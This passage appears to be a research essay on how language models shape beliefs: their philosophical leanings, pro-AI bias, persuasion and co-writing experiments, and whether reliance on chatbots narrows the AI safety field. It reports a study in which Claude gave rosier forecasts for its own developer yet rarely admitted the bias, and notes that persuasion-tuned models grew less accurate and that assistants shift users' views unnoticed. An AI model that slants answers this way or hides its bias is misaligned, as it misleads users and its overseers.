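Models vary more in how they play such games than in what they say about Newcomb's problem. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar their partner was to them, from 0% to 100%, and had them play a one-round game of this kind. Six went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected every time, even at 100%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and stopped cooperating above that. GPT-4o was inconsistent at every level. Many of the models that cooperated reasoned that similar players would make the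 same choice. That idea need not have come from LessWrong, since Douglas Hofstadter wrote about it in 1985 under the name "superrationality".

### Other philosophical questions

Newcomb's problem is one of 100 questions in the 2020 survey of philosophers, and the rest allow a wider comparison. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes how the philosopher David Freeborn gave the survey to a variety of models. The models often agreed with one another where philosophers are divided. They favoured vegetarian or vegan diets over eating meat, and their views tended to align with the clusters of beliefs Freeborn calls "Bayesian rationalist" and "effective altruist".

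This comparison bears more directly on the inheritance claim than the other comparisons with human opinion, because it concerns combinations of beliefs and not just single answers. It is hard to know how much weight to give it, since the university's article has no figures for how close the match was and does not explain how Freeborn drew the clusters. Many people who have never heard of effective altruism also think that eating animals is wrong. Freeborn suggests training data and system prompts as possible causes, and warns that a model may change its position under pressure in conversation.

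*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) gave eight models from six developers an 18-item questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and compared their scores with those of 5,171 adults. On average, the models scored lower than people on all four. The gap was largest for "alive", the belief that the world has intentions and isn't just mechanical, and smallest for "enticing", the belief that it is worth exploring.

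The low safety score appears to come from post-training, not from writing about catastrophe on forums or elsewhere on the web. The researchers compared the base version of Llama 3.1 70B with Meta's post-trained version. The base model scored within the human range for good, safe and alive, while the post-trained model scored significantly lower on all three, close to the commercial assistants.

The comparison covers only one pair of models. A base model that answers erratically will also tend to score near the middle of the scale, which could put it in the human range by chance. But the result does not support the idea that pessimistic text makes a model pessimistic about everything.

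Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave the eight models 42 broader questions about human nature, knowledge and society. Their answers agreed on about half of the possible positions, including that people are both rational and irrational, that the social and political order is unjust, and that the highest state of consciousness transcends the ego. The last view is not a common one among rationalists.

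### Enthusiasm for AI

Language models often recommend AI in practical advice, whereas they might be expected to steer people away from it if they had learned a general fear of AI from safety writing. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models, without mentioning AI, for five ranked suggestions on what to study, which career to choose, what to invest in or what company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. Nearly every list of subjects to study or companies to start included it, compared with 61% of the career lists and 41% of the investment lists.

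Good advice in 2026 might well include AI, so these percentages don't prove a bias. Salary estimates are easier to check. The researchers took 2,004 jobs from American government records and matched AI jobs with others of the same occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others, and all 11 models showed a larger overestimate for the AI jobs. When the researchers changed only the job title, an AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%, although the real AI jobs paid 2.7% more than their matches. The models also overestimated how many degrees and certificates AI courses award, compared with other computing courses.

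Trabelsi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models expressed more positive attitudes than people do towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. This fits poorly with a simple account in which models have absorbed the forums' alarm. But believing that AI is dangerous is compatible with believing that it will transform the economy, and many rationalists believe both. A model could give a 10% chance of disaster and still recommend a degree in machine learning. Company announcements, technology news and job advertisements would explain the enthusiasm at least as well as forum posts.

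A forecast can also depend on who made the model. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Claude models also favoured their own company when a user showed them a tweet criticising language models and asked whether such models would lead to artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's models showed no such bias on these questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. In the bubble test, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that its estimate was biased.

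Many of the effects were small. The researchers also developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the comparison between companies may be unfair to Claude. Still, the name of the investment should not affect the estimated chance that a whole industry's share prices collapse. LessWrong's norms would count such a shift as an error, and a model that had fully taken on the forum's style would at least have admitted to it. Claude gave a percentage but did not admit that the name had affected it.

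The shift is also a reason not to read any model's percentage as a settled belief. Kauk used one English prompt that named no company, and a different wording might have changed the 10% figure.

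## Effects on users' beliefs and language

An assistant that puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% narrows the range of users' beliefs only if they adopt its estimate. Researchers have tested how far people adopt a model's views by having them write or talk with a model that favors one side, mostly on political subjects.

In some of these experiments, researchers told the model to persuade the user. In others, they gave a writing assistant a hidden bias, or added no bias and measured the model's default behavior. The claim about the rationalist style concerns default behavior, since no developer is known to instruct its assistant to spread LessWrong's opinions.

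### Writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly prompted it to argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

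Participants were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side their assistant favoured, and the opinions in their writing differed from the control group's by about half a standard deviation. Laziness explains some of this, because people who finished quickly shifted most towards the assistant's side. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help, and those who spent four to six minutes on the task still shifted by a third of a standard deviation.

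In a survey after the task, 45% of people who used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Attitudes shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. This was less than half the effect on the writing. Few participants noticed the bias. Among those whose views differed from the assistant's suggestions, 30% said the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with only 10% of those whose views matched.

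The researchers surveyed participants minutes after the writing and had not recorded their opinions beforehand. Some of the same team did record prior opinions in a larger study, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes that study's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total.

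In the first experiment, people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those without one. The assistant also had a stronger effect than a list of the same arguments that another group read before writing. About 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its suggestions, and their views also shifted towards its position. But because they chose whether to accept suggestions, they may have differed from the control group in other ways.

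In the second experiment, the researchers measured opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking weeks before the writing task. The attitudes of those who wrote with the assistant again moved towards the views it suggested, while the control group's did not. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The study did not test whether the shift lasted.

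*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might work. In that study, an assistant's suggestions focused people's attention on particular framings and affected which ideas felt natural to pursue next, much as news coverage affects which issues people think about. If this is right, an assistant that always brought up loss of control could lead people to write about that danger, even if it never argued that this danger was the most serious. The study did not strictly test cause and effect, and its assistant was designed to be opinionated.

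All these assistants were much more one-sided than an ordinary chatbot. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the side the researchers had chosen.

### Models told to persuade

The largest trials tested open persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models instructed to change the person's mind on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the model's position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

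The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted people's views by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3. In a follow-up a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Factual claims seemed to matter most. Models told to provide information moved people by 10.6 points, and models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points, whether or not the claims were accurate, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. This suggests that an assistant that said only "15%" would persuade few people, and that one that listed ten reasons to fear loss of control would persuade more.

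In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, some of the same researchers (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours, but the models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. A model limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

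These results are a rough upper limit on the effect of a default framing in one conversation, because a user who asks about a career and gets one sentence about AI risk reads far less argument than someone who debates a model for nine minutes. However, a default framing reaches everyone who asks, without anyone having to find an audience for it, and OpenAI reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users.

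### What models do to a text by default

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, came closer to testing models' defaults, because they did not tell their models to favor a side. They had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating. Participants could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

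More than 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones a model had helped to write. On scales of 0 to 100, the model's help made writers seem 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme and 0.8 points less open to changing their minds. LessWrong asks its members for the opposite, so if the models were passing on the forum's style, readers should have found the writers more tentative.

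The model's help also made writers sound more alike in confidence. Those whose own paragraphs had sounded least confident gained about 18 points, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3. The standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5. Readers therefore lost some cues to which writers were unsure, so the range of epistemic styles narrowed even if nobody's opinion changed. The study did not test whether the writers themselves became more confident.

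In a separate experiment, paragraphs written with a model's help moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than paragraphs people had written alone. The difference came from the cases where the model had most changed readers' impressions of the writer.

Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the effect on how extreme writers seemed. Generating several drafts and choosing the one least likely to distort the position cut the effect by 55%, but writers then preferred the model's version in 49% of cases, down from 59%. A company that wants people to like its writing tool therefore has a reason to leave the distortion in.

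Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) examined the direction of such changes in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They had nine models draft or "improve" social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to keep the writer's voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers then scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Making posts clearer might raise supporters' scores and lower opponents' scores, so they measured the average shift across both sides.

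Models from several families shifted posts in favour of gun control and against atheism. When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved existing posts, it shifted them in favour of feminism, abortion, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Models may make posts more positive, which would explain the shift towards Trump where a left-wing lean would not. This would also fit Röttger's finding that help from models makes writers seem friendlier and more optimistic.

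The shifts correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinions in the models' answers to direct questions. On atheism, the models' answers were favourable, but their edits made posts less favourable to it. A model's answers about AI risk would therefore be an unreliable guide to how it edits posts on the subject.

A developer's instructions can also make a model favor one side. Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt the "Explain this post" feature on X, which has Grok add context to users' posts, and tried it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok supported the position of anti-abortion posts much more often than that of pro-choice posts. Most of the gap came from one line in X's instructions, a request for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

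### How small shifts add up

A post edited by an AI can affect readers, whose own posts the same AI then edits. In the network model that Tsirtsis and colleagues use, each person's opinion at every step is a weighted average of their original opinion and the AI-edited opinions they see from others. Each edit moves an opinion part of the way towards a fixed point that the AI treats as neutral.

If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the final shift in average opinion is the AI's one-off bias multiplied by:

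(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ) × e)

λ is the weight people give their original opinion, and e is the fraction of the distance to the neutral point that one edit covers. Suppose e is 0.1. If λ is 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.9, so a bias of 2 points grows to nearly 4. If people are more easily influenced and λ is 0.1, the multiplier is about 4.7, and the same bias grows to more than 9 points.

The researchers also simulated both opinions about abortion and how they changed on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, assuming that 60% of them always used Gemma to edit their posts. The shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. That is the largest ratio across many settings, and a small one-off bias can make the ratio large.

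A simpler model shows what would happen if people consulted an assistant directly. Suppose that people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe average 30%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the assistant always says 10%. In each round, everyone moves a tenth of the way towards its figure:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × 10%

Each round multiplies the difference between any two people's figures by 0.9, and so multiplies the variance by 0.81. After five rounds, the variance is 0.81⁵, or about 35%, of its original value. The average has moved from 30% to 21.8%, about two fifths of the way to the assistant's figure. The table shows how these results change under different assumptions.

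| Assumption | Average after five rounds | Variance, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves a tenth of the way towards 10% | 21.8% | 35% |
| Only a third of people ever move | 27.3% | 82% |
| Half use a model that says 10%, half one that says 50% | 30.0% | 52% |
| The model repeats each user's own estimate | 30.0% | 100% |

People do not always follow an AI's advice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. When it differed from theirs, they changed their minds only about a third of the time. Someone with a firm political opinion might change their mind less often.

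If people use models that disagree, they can end up in groups with different beliefs. In the table's third case, the variance falls at first, but after many rounds half the people are at 10% and half at 50%, and the variance has returned to its starting value. Using different models is unlikely to preserve variety in beliefs about AI risk, because the models in Kauk's study gave similar estimates.

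Users also influence models. When participants in the 2023 experiment argued strongly against the assistant's assigned position, GPT-3 tended to adopt their view, so Jakesch and colleagues had to insert a second hidden prompt to keep it arguing for its assigned position. A chatbot that adapts to its user in this way would reinforce differences between people.

The simple model also assumes that each shift is permanent, but more than half of GPT-4o's persuasive effect had faded after a month. Someone who consulted an assistant about AI risk once a year would probably drift back toward their earlier view between conversations, but someone who asked daily might not.

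### Words people pick up

Changes in language are easier to observe than changes in belief. Trott's *Language models and language change* reviews a study of scientific abstracts that used each word's trend before ChatGPT's release to forecast its frequency afterward. Words such as "delves", "underscores" and "crucial" appeared more often than forecast. Another study found similar trends in podcasts and in academic talks on YouTube.

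The abstracts are weak evidence that people have changed how they write, because a model may have written the relevant sentences. Speech is better evidence, although some speakers read from scripts that a model helped draft. A speaker may also have picked up a word from colleagues who never use a chatbot, in which case the model influenced the speaker indirectly.

Trott also describes an experiment in which people wrote argumentative essays alone, with suggestions from GPT-3, or with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. The essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written alone, and shared more five-word sequences. The essays written with GPT-3 were not significantly more alike than those written alone. This suggests that post-training, more than the original web text, made the essays converge.

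Sourati and colleagues report that writing styles have also become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers. They describe a feedback loop in which models favour common ways of writing, people adopt them, and the range of human expression shrinks. Trott considers whether people's language will instead diverge as models adapt to individual users, but finds that most of the evidence so far supports convergence.

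None of this shows that people think differently. Someone who starts saying "crucial" may hold the same beliefs with the same confidence as before. Even if people began to say "I'd put it at 70%", they might only be using a new phrase for "probably". Researchers would have to compare people's calibration before and after they started using a chatbot to find out whether their judgement had changed.

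### Changing people's views of AI

An experiment on the inheritance claim would have people ask an assistant an open question about the future of AI. Researchers would randomly assign each person to see the assistant's ordinary answer, the same answer with its percentages changed to words, or the same answer with a different danger named first. They would then ask everyone for their own estimate and main worry, and ask again a month later.

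A talk at Harvard in March 2026 gives some idea of how far a person can change an audience's views. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, then took questions. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

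Survey respondents estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming companies face little outside interference. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most did not change their estimate, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

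People who choose to attend a talk about extinction are not typical, and the survey had no control group. Some attendees may have given higher numbers because they had just heard an hour of argument for higher numbers. The survey also offered only seven ranges, so a small change of mind could register as a 20-point jump or not at all. The rise therefore can't be compared directly with the 10 points or so in the persuasion trials.

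The audience's starting point matters as much as the size of the rise. Kauk's models gave a similar outcome about a 10% chance, without the assumption about outside interference. If people at the Harvard talk had moved towards that figure, their estimates would have fallen. An assistant with the same default would make a person who had never thought about extinction more worried and a committed pessimist less worried. The inheritance claim therefore implies that chatbots draw people towards the same estimate, not that they make everyone more afraid of AI.

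### The case that chatbots moderate opinion

Some writers welcome this kind of convergence. The philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media gave influence to ordinary people's beliefs and biases, and that language models are returning that influence to experts. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes him calling models a "technocratising force". His argument builds on one by the journalist Dylan Matthews, who, according to the news site Hvylya, calls models an "epistemically converging" technology that brings people's pictures of reality closer together.

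Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, argues that people who ask a chatbot instead of scrolling through a feed should get better information and see less from the political fringes. This is because social media feeds reward whatever holds people's attention, whereas AI companies build their products largely for lawyers, bankers and other professionals who need accurate answers. Kotran adds that a quarter of American adults now use chatbots daily, and that searching for information is the most common use.

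In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 2026), Financial Times data journalist John Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey answers about policy and society to examine how the most popular chatbots shape political conversations. All the chatbots nudged people away from the most extreme positions. According to Hvylya, Grok nudged users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left.

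UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" and disputed the labels "center-left" and "center-right". If the labels misplace the centre, a push towards it would not moderate opinion. Kotran describes the test as a simulation, so it can show which way a chatbot would push someone, but not whether that person's opinion would change or whether the change would last.

The experiments on users give the theory mixed support. They show that people move towards a model's position, often without noticing, as Williams's argument requires. But that position need not be moderate. Hackenburg's models persuaded people of whichever side the researchers assigned, and X's instruction to challenge mainstream narratives was enough to slant Grok's explanations. Röttger's results are harder to reconcile with the theory, because nobody asked the models to take a side and their help still made people's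 opinions seem more extreme. A chatbot could therefore give people more moderate text to read and still make their own writing sound more polarised.

In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel call the optimistic view "seductive" but reject it. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI is unlikely to transform public opinion in either direction, because most people will keep consuming little political news and lasting changes of opinion are hard to produce at scale. The one-month follow-up to the GPT-4o conversations only partly supports this. Most of the effect had faded, but the 4 points out of 10 that remained are a lot for one short conversation.

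The same change can both moderate people's beliefs and homogenize them. If everyone moves towards a model's answer, conspiracy theorists move closer to the evidence, but well-informed dissenters move closer to the majority. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the model is right, which is easier to check for vaccines than for the future of AI.

Williams's argument is harder to apply to subjects on which models may have learned from the rationalist forums, because a model's answer isn't always clearly the expert one. On extinction, the models' estimates are close enough to AI researchers' to pass for expert opinion. On Newcomb's problem, the models tested took one box, while most decision theorists would take two, so a student who deferred to a chatbot would move away from the specialists' view and towards LessWrong's.

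## Language models and the range of views in AI safety

Some AI safety researchers fear that their use of language models creates a feedback loop. Their small field writes much of the text on AI risk, and models learn the field's assumptions from it. Researchers then use the models to find ideas, draft papers and judge results, and their publications become training text for later models. If every round favoured the same few ideas, researchers could mistake the models' agreement for independent support.

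### How much of the loop is documented

The first step is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Rationalist forums make up a tiny part of any general corpus, and their share of the writing on AI risk is unknown.

Some evidence supports the second step. Models that endorse functional decision theory by name almost certainly learned it from the community's writing. The 88% of answers that gave rogue AI as the most likely cause of catastrophe are weaker evidence, because the question's wording favoured that answer.

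The third step has clearer examples. Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write their alignment test questions from popular safety texts, so the model's interpretation of the concerns in those texts determined what counted as good behaviour in the study. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to grade how well its models follow the company's guidelines.

As for the fourth step, the forums now openly publish text by models. In 2026 LessWrong gave its authors a way to insert blocks of AI-written text under the model's name, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote part of the announcement. One effective altruist has been experimenting with an entirely model-written wiki about humanity's long-term future, and warns that any percentage without a citation may be Claude's guess. A later model trained on such a guess would learn a rationalist-style probability that no person had estimated.

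Developers also train models directly on text that other models wrote, without going through the web, as in the experiments with stories about well-behaved AI systems. But nobody seems to have traced a single idea from a forum to a model, then into a researcher's paper and the next model.

### When a loop narrows

A loop doesn't have to amplify anything. Suppose the community writes 15% of the human text on AI risk, and models write 40% of all new text on the subject. Suppose also that each generation of models trains only on text that appeared since the last one. Then:

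next share = 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × g × current share

Here g is the community's share of the ideas in model output divided by its share in the training text. If g is 1, its share of the training text stays at 15%. If g is 1.5, the share rises to 18% after one round and eventually levels off at 22.5%. If g is 0.5, it falls towards 11.25%.

These numbers are invented, but they show that the loop increases the community's share only if models overuse its ideas. The evidence that they do is mixed. Two models preferred functional decision theory in every answer, surely a higher rate than in their training text. But help from models made British writers sound more confident and less open to changing their minds, so the habit of expressing doubt might become rarer with each round.

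The value of g could also change even if the text did not. In their review of earlier research, Peter and colleagues find that post-training is the most consistently identified cause of narrow output. They also cite evidence that training on model-written text reduces variety further and that models make their users' work more alike. They suggest that these effects may reinforce each other.

Other sciences show little sign so far of a general collapse in variety. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured how much vocabulary differed between scientific papers before and after chatbots became common. In physics and mathematics, the variety of topics hardly changed. In health and the life sciences it fell, and the decline sped up after 2022, but much of the decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, so papers can come to sound alike without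 their subjects becoming less varied. AI safety is a much smaller field, though, and its members probably use chatbots more than most scientists do.

### A close-knit field

This kind of loop would matter less if AI safety drew on many independent groups. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that the field mostly grew out of one, an "epistemic community" whose members share both values and ways of producing knowledge. Forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold the community together. A student might join a reading group, find the forums, take career advice from the same community and later build language models at a technology company while still reading research on the forums.

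Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that donors with strong ties to effective altruism dominate the field's funding. They fund nonprofits as well as MATS and ARENA, which train new researchers. Many researchers live, work and socialise together in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Members of the Alignment Forum must have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in alignment research is not enough to join. Transformer is itself an insider, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the effective altruist grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

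Some of Transformer's interviewees think this closeness affects the research. When the Montreal professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary machine-learning venues, they often answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Transformer also quotes a paper on research into "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals. The paper warns that a small, overlapping set of authors, all of whom already worry about AI, may read too much into odd behaviour by models, and compares them with the researchers who overestimated apes' grasp of language half a century ago.

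Estimates of the money involved cover different categories and periods, so they can't be added together. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in grants in 2025 went to "long-term and existential risk", mostly AI safety, compared with about $150 million for global health and development. Transformer reports more than $205 million since January 2024 for groups "navigating transformative AI", and the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch reports $336 million for safety research focused on alignment. By any of these estimates, one funder has a great deal of influence over which research gets done.

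Other critics object to effective altruism's ties with AI companies. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. The much more hostile *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that its stock market listing will send billions of dollars to the movement. Rao, who has known many rationalists for nearly 20 years, describes in *EA Safety* (2026) how their scene grew from a blog into a group of powerful institutions.

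The Trump administration makes almost the opposite complaint. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that officials accuse effective altruists of obstructing American AI. Williams and the officials agree that the movement has influence inside the companies, but disagree about whether it speeds them up or slows them down. None of these critics shows that staff have passed their opinions on to a model.

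Researchers in AI safety and in its nearest neighbour, AI ethics, which studies present harms such as discrimination, mostly co-author papers within their own field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors stayed within safety or within ethics. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised this to 90.7%, so a few people provide many of the connections between the fields. But the study's keywords also classified 51% of authors with at least two papers as mixed. Individual researchers therefore seem to work across both fields more often than the 83.1% suggests.

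Safety research also covers a narrow range of topics and methods. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), three topics account for 72% of 2,182 safety papers: how models work internally, how to attack them, and how to train them to behave as intended. Almost all the papers (93.8%) rely on automated measurements, and only about 1% study people. A language model asked for a typical safety project would presumably suggest an automated test of models, regardless of what it had learned from LessWrong.

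### Disagreement and growth

A tightly connected field can still contain deep disagreements. Amodei and Yampolskiy both worry about AI catastrophe, but Amodei runs a company that builds advanced AI, while Yampolskiy considers disaster almost certain. Researchers also disagree about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for it "misguided", and Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of that work.

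Effective altruists also disagree about their movement's future. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* argues for moving beyond traditional AI safety to neglected subjects such as AI welfare and the concentration of power. *The soul of EA is in trouble* warns that many prominent members now think of themselves only as people working on AI safety. These positions would lead to different research, though an outsider might see them as variations on one worldview.

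The field has also grown well beyond the forums. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and a Harvard interpretability researcher calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) counts Google Research, Meta, several university groups and the UK AI Security Institute among the organisations doing safety research. Governments, companies and philanthropists jointly fund Britain's Alignment Project. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors who had published only on safety, and many of them have presumably never posted on LessWrong.

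Newer arrivals to AI safety don't necessarily write like rationalists. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found that nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some depth. In a separate audit of eight papers, hardly any gave a structured or numerical account of their uncertainty. Most alignment papers in these small samples therefore express doubt in prose, as other scientists do, rather than with a probability, as is the practice on the forum.

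Navaie's pilot also gives a better reason for concern than vocabulary does. None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or external testing of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share of papers that do could be as high as about 28%. Researchers who share assumptions can still find their mistakes if somebody else repeats the work, but few people seem to do this. If researchers instead asked the same model to check each other's results, the model's mistakes could affect both the original study and the check.

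Every specialised field has a shared vocabulary, so having one doesn't prove groupthink. Stating a P(doom) can reveal disagreement, as numbers did among Sherman Kent's colleagues. The independent researcher Alex Altair told Transformer that working with people he already knows is "so much easier" than vetting strangers, and shared terms presumably save time in the same way. But someone who rejects the terms, for instance by refusing to estimate the probability of extinction, may find it harder to join the discussion.

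Fear of extinction has also spread beyond the community. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. A model could now pick up that fear from the general public. Some safety researchers also study the loss of variety, and *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* argues that this loss should be a central concern of AI safety.

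### What researchers say about working with models

In 2026 some members of the field began to worry that using the same AI tools would lead researchers to make the same default choices. Many safety researchers now depend on Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex for experiments and ask chatbots for advice on theory. According to one argument on LessWrong, this makes projects that the models do well quick and easy, while researchers who choose projects the models do badly look slow. If the models also favour certain methods or interpretations, everyone who uses them drifts in the same direction, and the ideas they neglect might include the ones the field most needs.

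A model can change what a field studies just by making some kinds of work easier, even if it spreads no false beliefs. Suppose a team can finish ten standard experiments with a model in the time it takes to work out one unusual idea without help. Even a researcher who thinks the idea is five times as valuable as a standard experiment would choose the ten experiments. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) makes a related prediction about science in general, that research agents will favour well-known methods and highly cited papers, so a researcher who relies on these agents may never see work in other languages or by less visible groups.

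A researcher on the EA Forum makes another complaint, about a day-long meeting to write a grant proposal on AI safety. The lead author opened with ten ideas from ChatGPT and cancelled the planned brainstorming. The participants spent the day filling in those ideas, and the proposal won funding. The researcher found the ideas stale and too American for a European project, and concluded that people should not use models for brainstorming or for the core of their writing, but could use them for searching, editing and data analysis.

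This is one person's recollection, but it illustrates how a model can narrow a group's choices even if every member is free to disagree. It also fits poorly with the claim that models have inherited the rationalists' view of AI. The researcher complains about the stock subjects in AI-assisted proposals, which are transparency, accountability, fairness and accuracy. These are closer to AI ethics and government policy documents than to LessWrong's traditional concerns, so the models may be leading safety researchers away from the forums' ideas.

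### Too little text on alignment

A few years ago, people complained that models had learned too little from the field of AI safety. In early 2024, around the release of Claude 3, an alignment theorist found earlier versions of Claude useful for programming but nearly useless for the mathematical philosophy behind some alignment research. Claude mostly agreed with the theorist and repeated their points. One explanation was that models had little relevant text to train on because alignment is so specialised.

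The AI safety community could be overrepresented in training data and still have written far too little to teach a language model to do original research, even if its forums supplied half of all the text on AI risk. Thousands of posts may argue that a powerful AI system would resist shutdown, while only a few work through a mathematical model of the problem. A language model trained on both would learn the conclusion more easily than the method. On this account, the community supplied a disproportionate share of the opinions available to models, but fewer worked examples than programmers did.

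The complaint no longer holds in general. Models have become far better at mathematics and programming, and they can reason through problems that have no close example in their training text. The newer complaint, that safety researchers depend on models too much, would make little sense if the models were still useless. The narrower objection that models' own research ideas are unoriginal may still hold. But training on more alignment text might not fix that, because a model can know a subject well and still suggest the most common idea in it.

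### Simulated researchers with one adviser

The theory of monoculture explains why sharing a good adviser can harm a group. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) simulates a community of 100 researchers, each with 20 yes-or-no choices that stand for beliefs, tools and methods. How well each choice works depends on five of the others, so a researcher can get stuck with a combination that no single change improves, even though a much better one exists.

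Without AI, the researchers either try changing one choice at random or copy their most successful neighbour. Copying spreads good solutions quickly, but if researchers copy too often, the whole community settles on a mediocre solution before anyone finds a better one.

The simulation then gave the researchers an AI that recommended settings for four of the 20 choices, taken from one of the ten most successful researchers. The team measured variety as the share of choices on which two researchers differed, which started at about half. Variety fell faster with this shared AI than without it. The community did well in the early rounds but got stuck on a poor solution.

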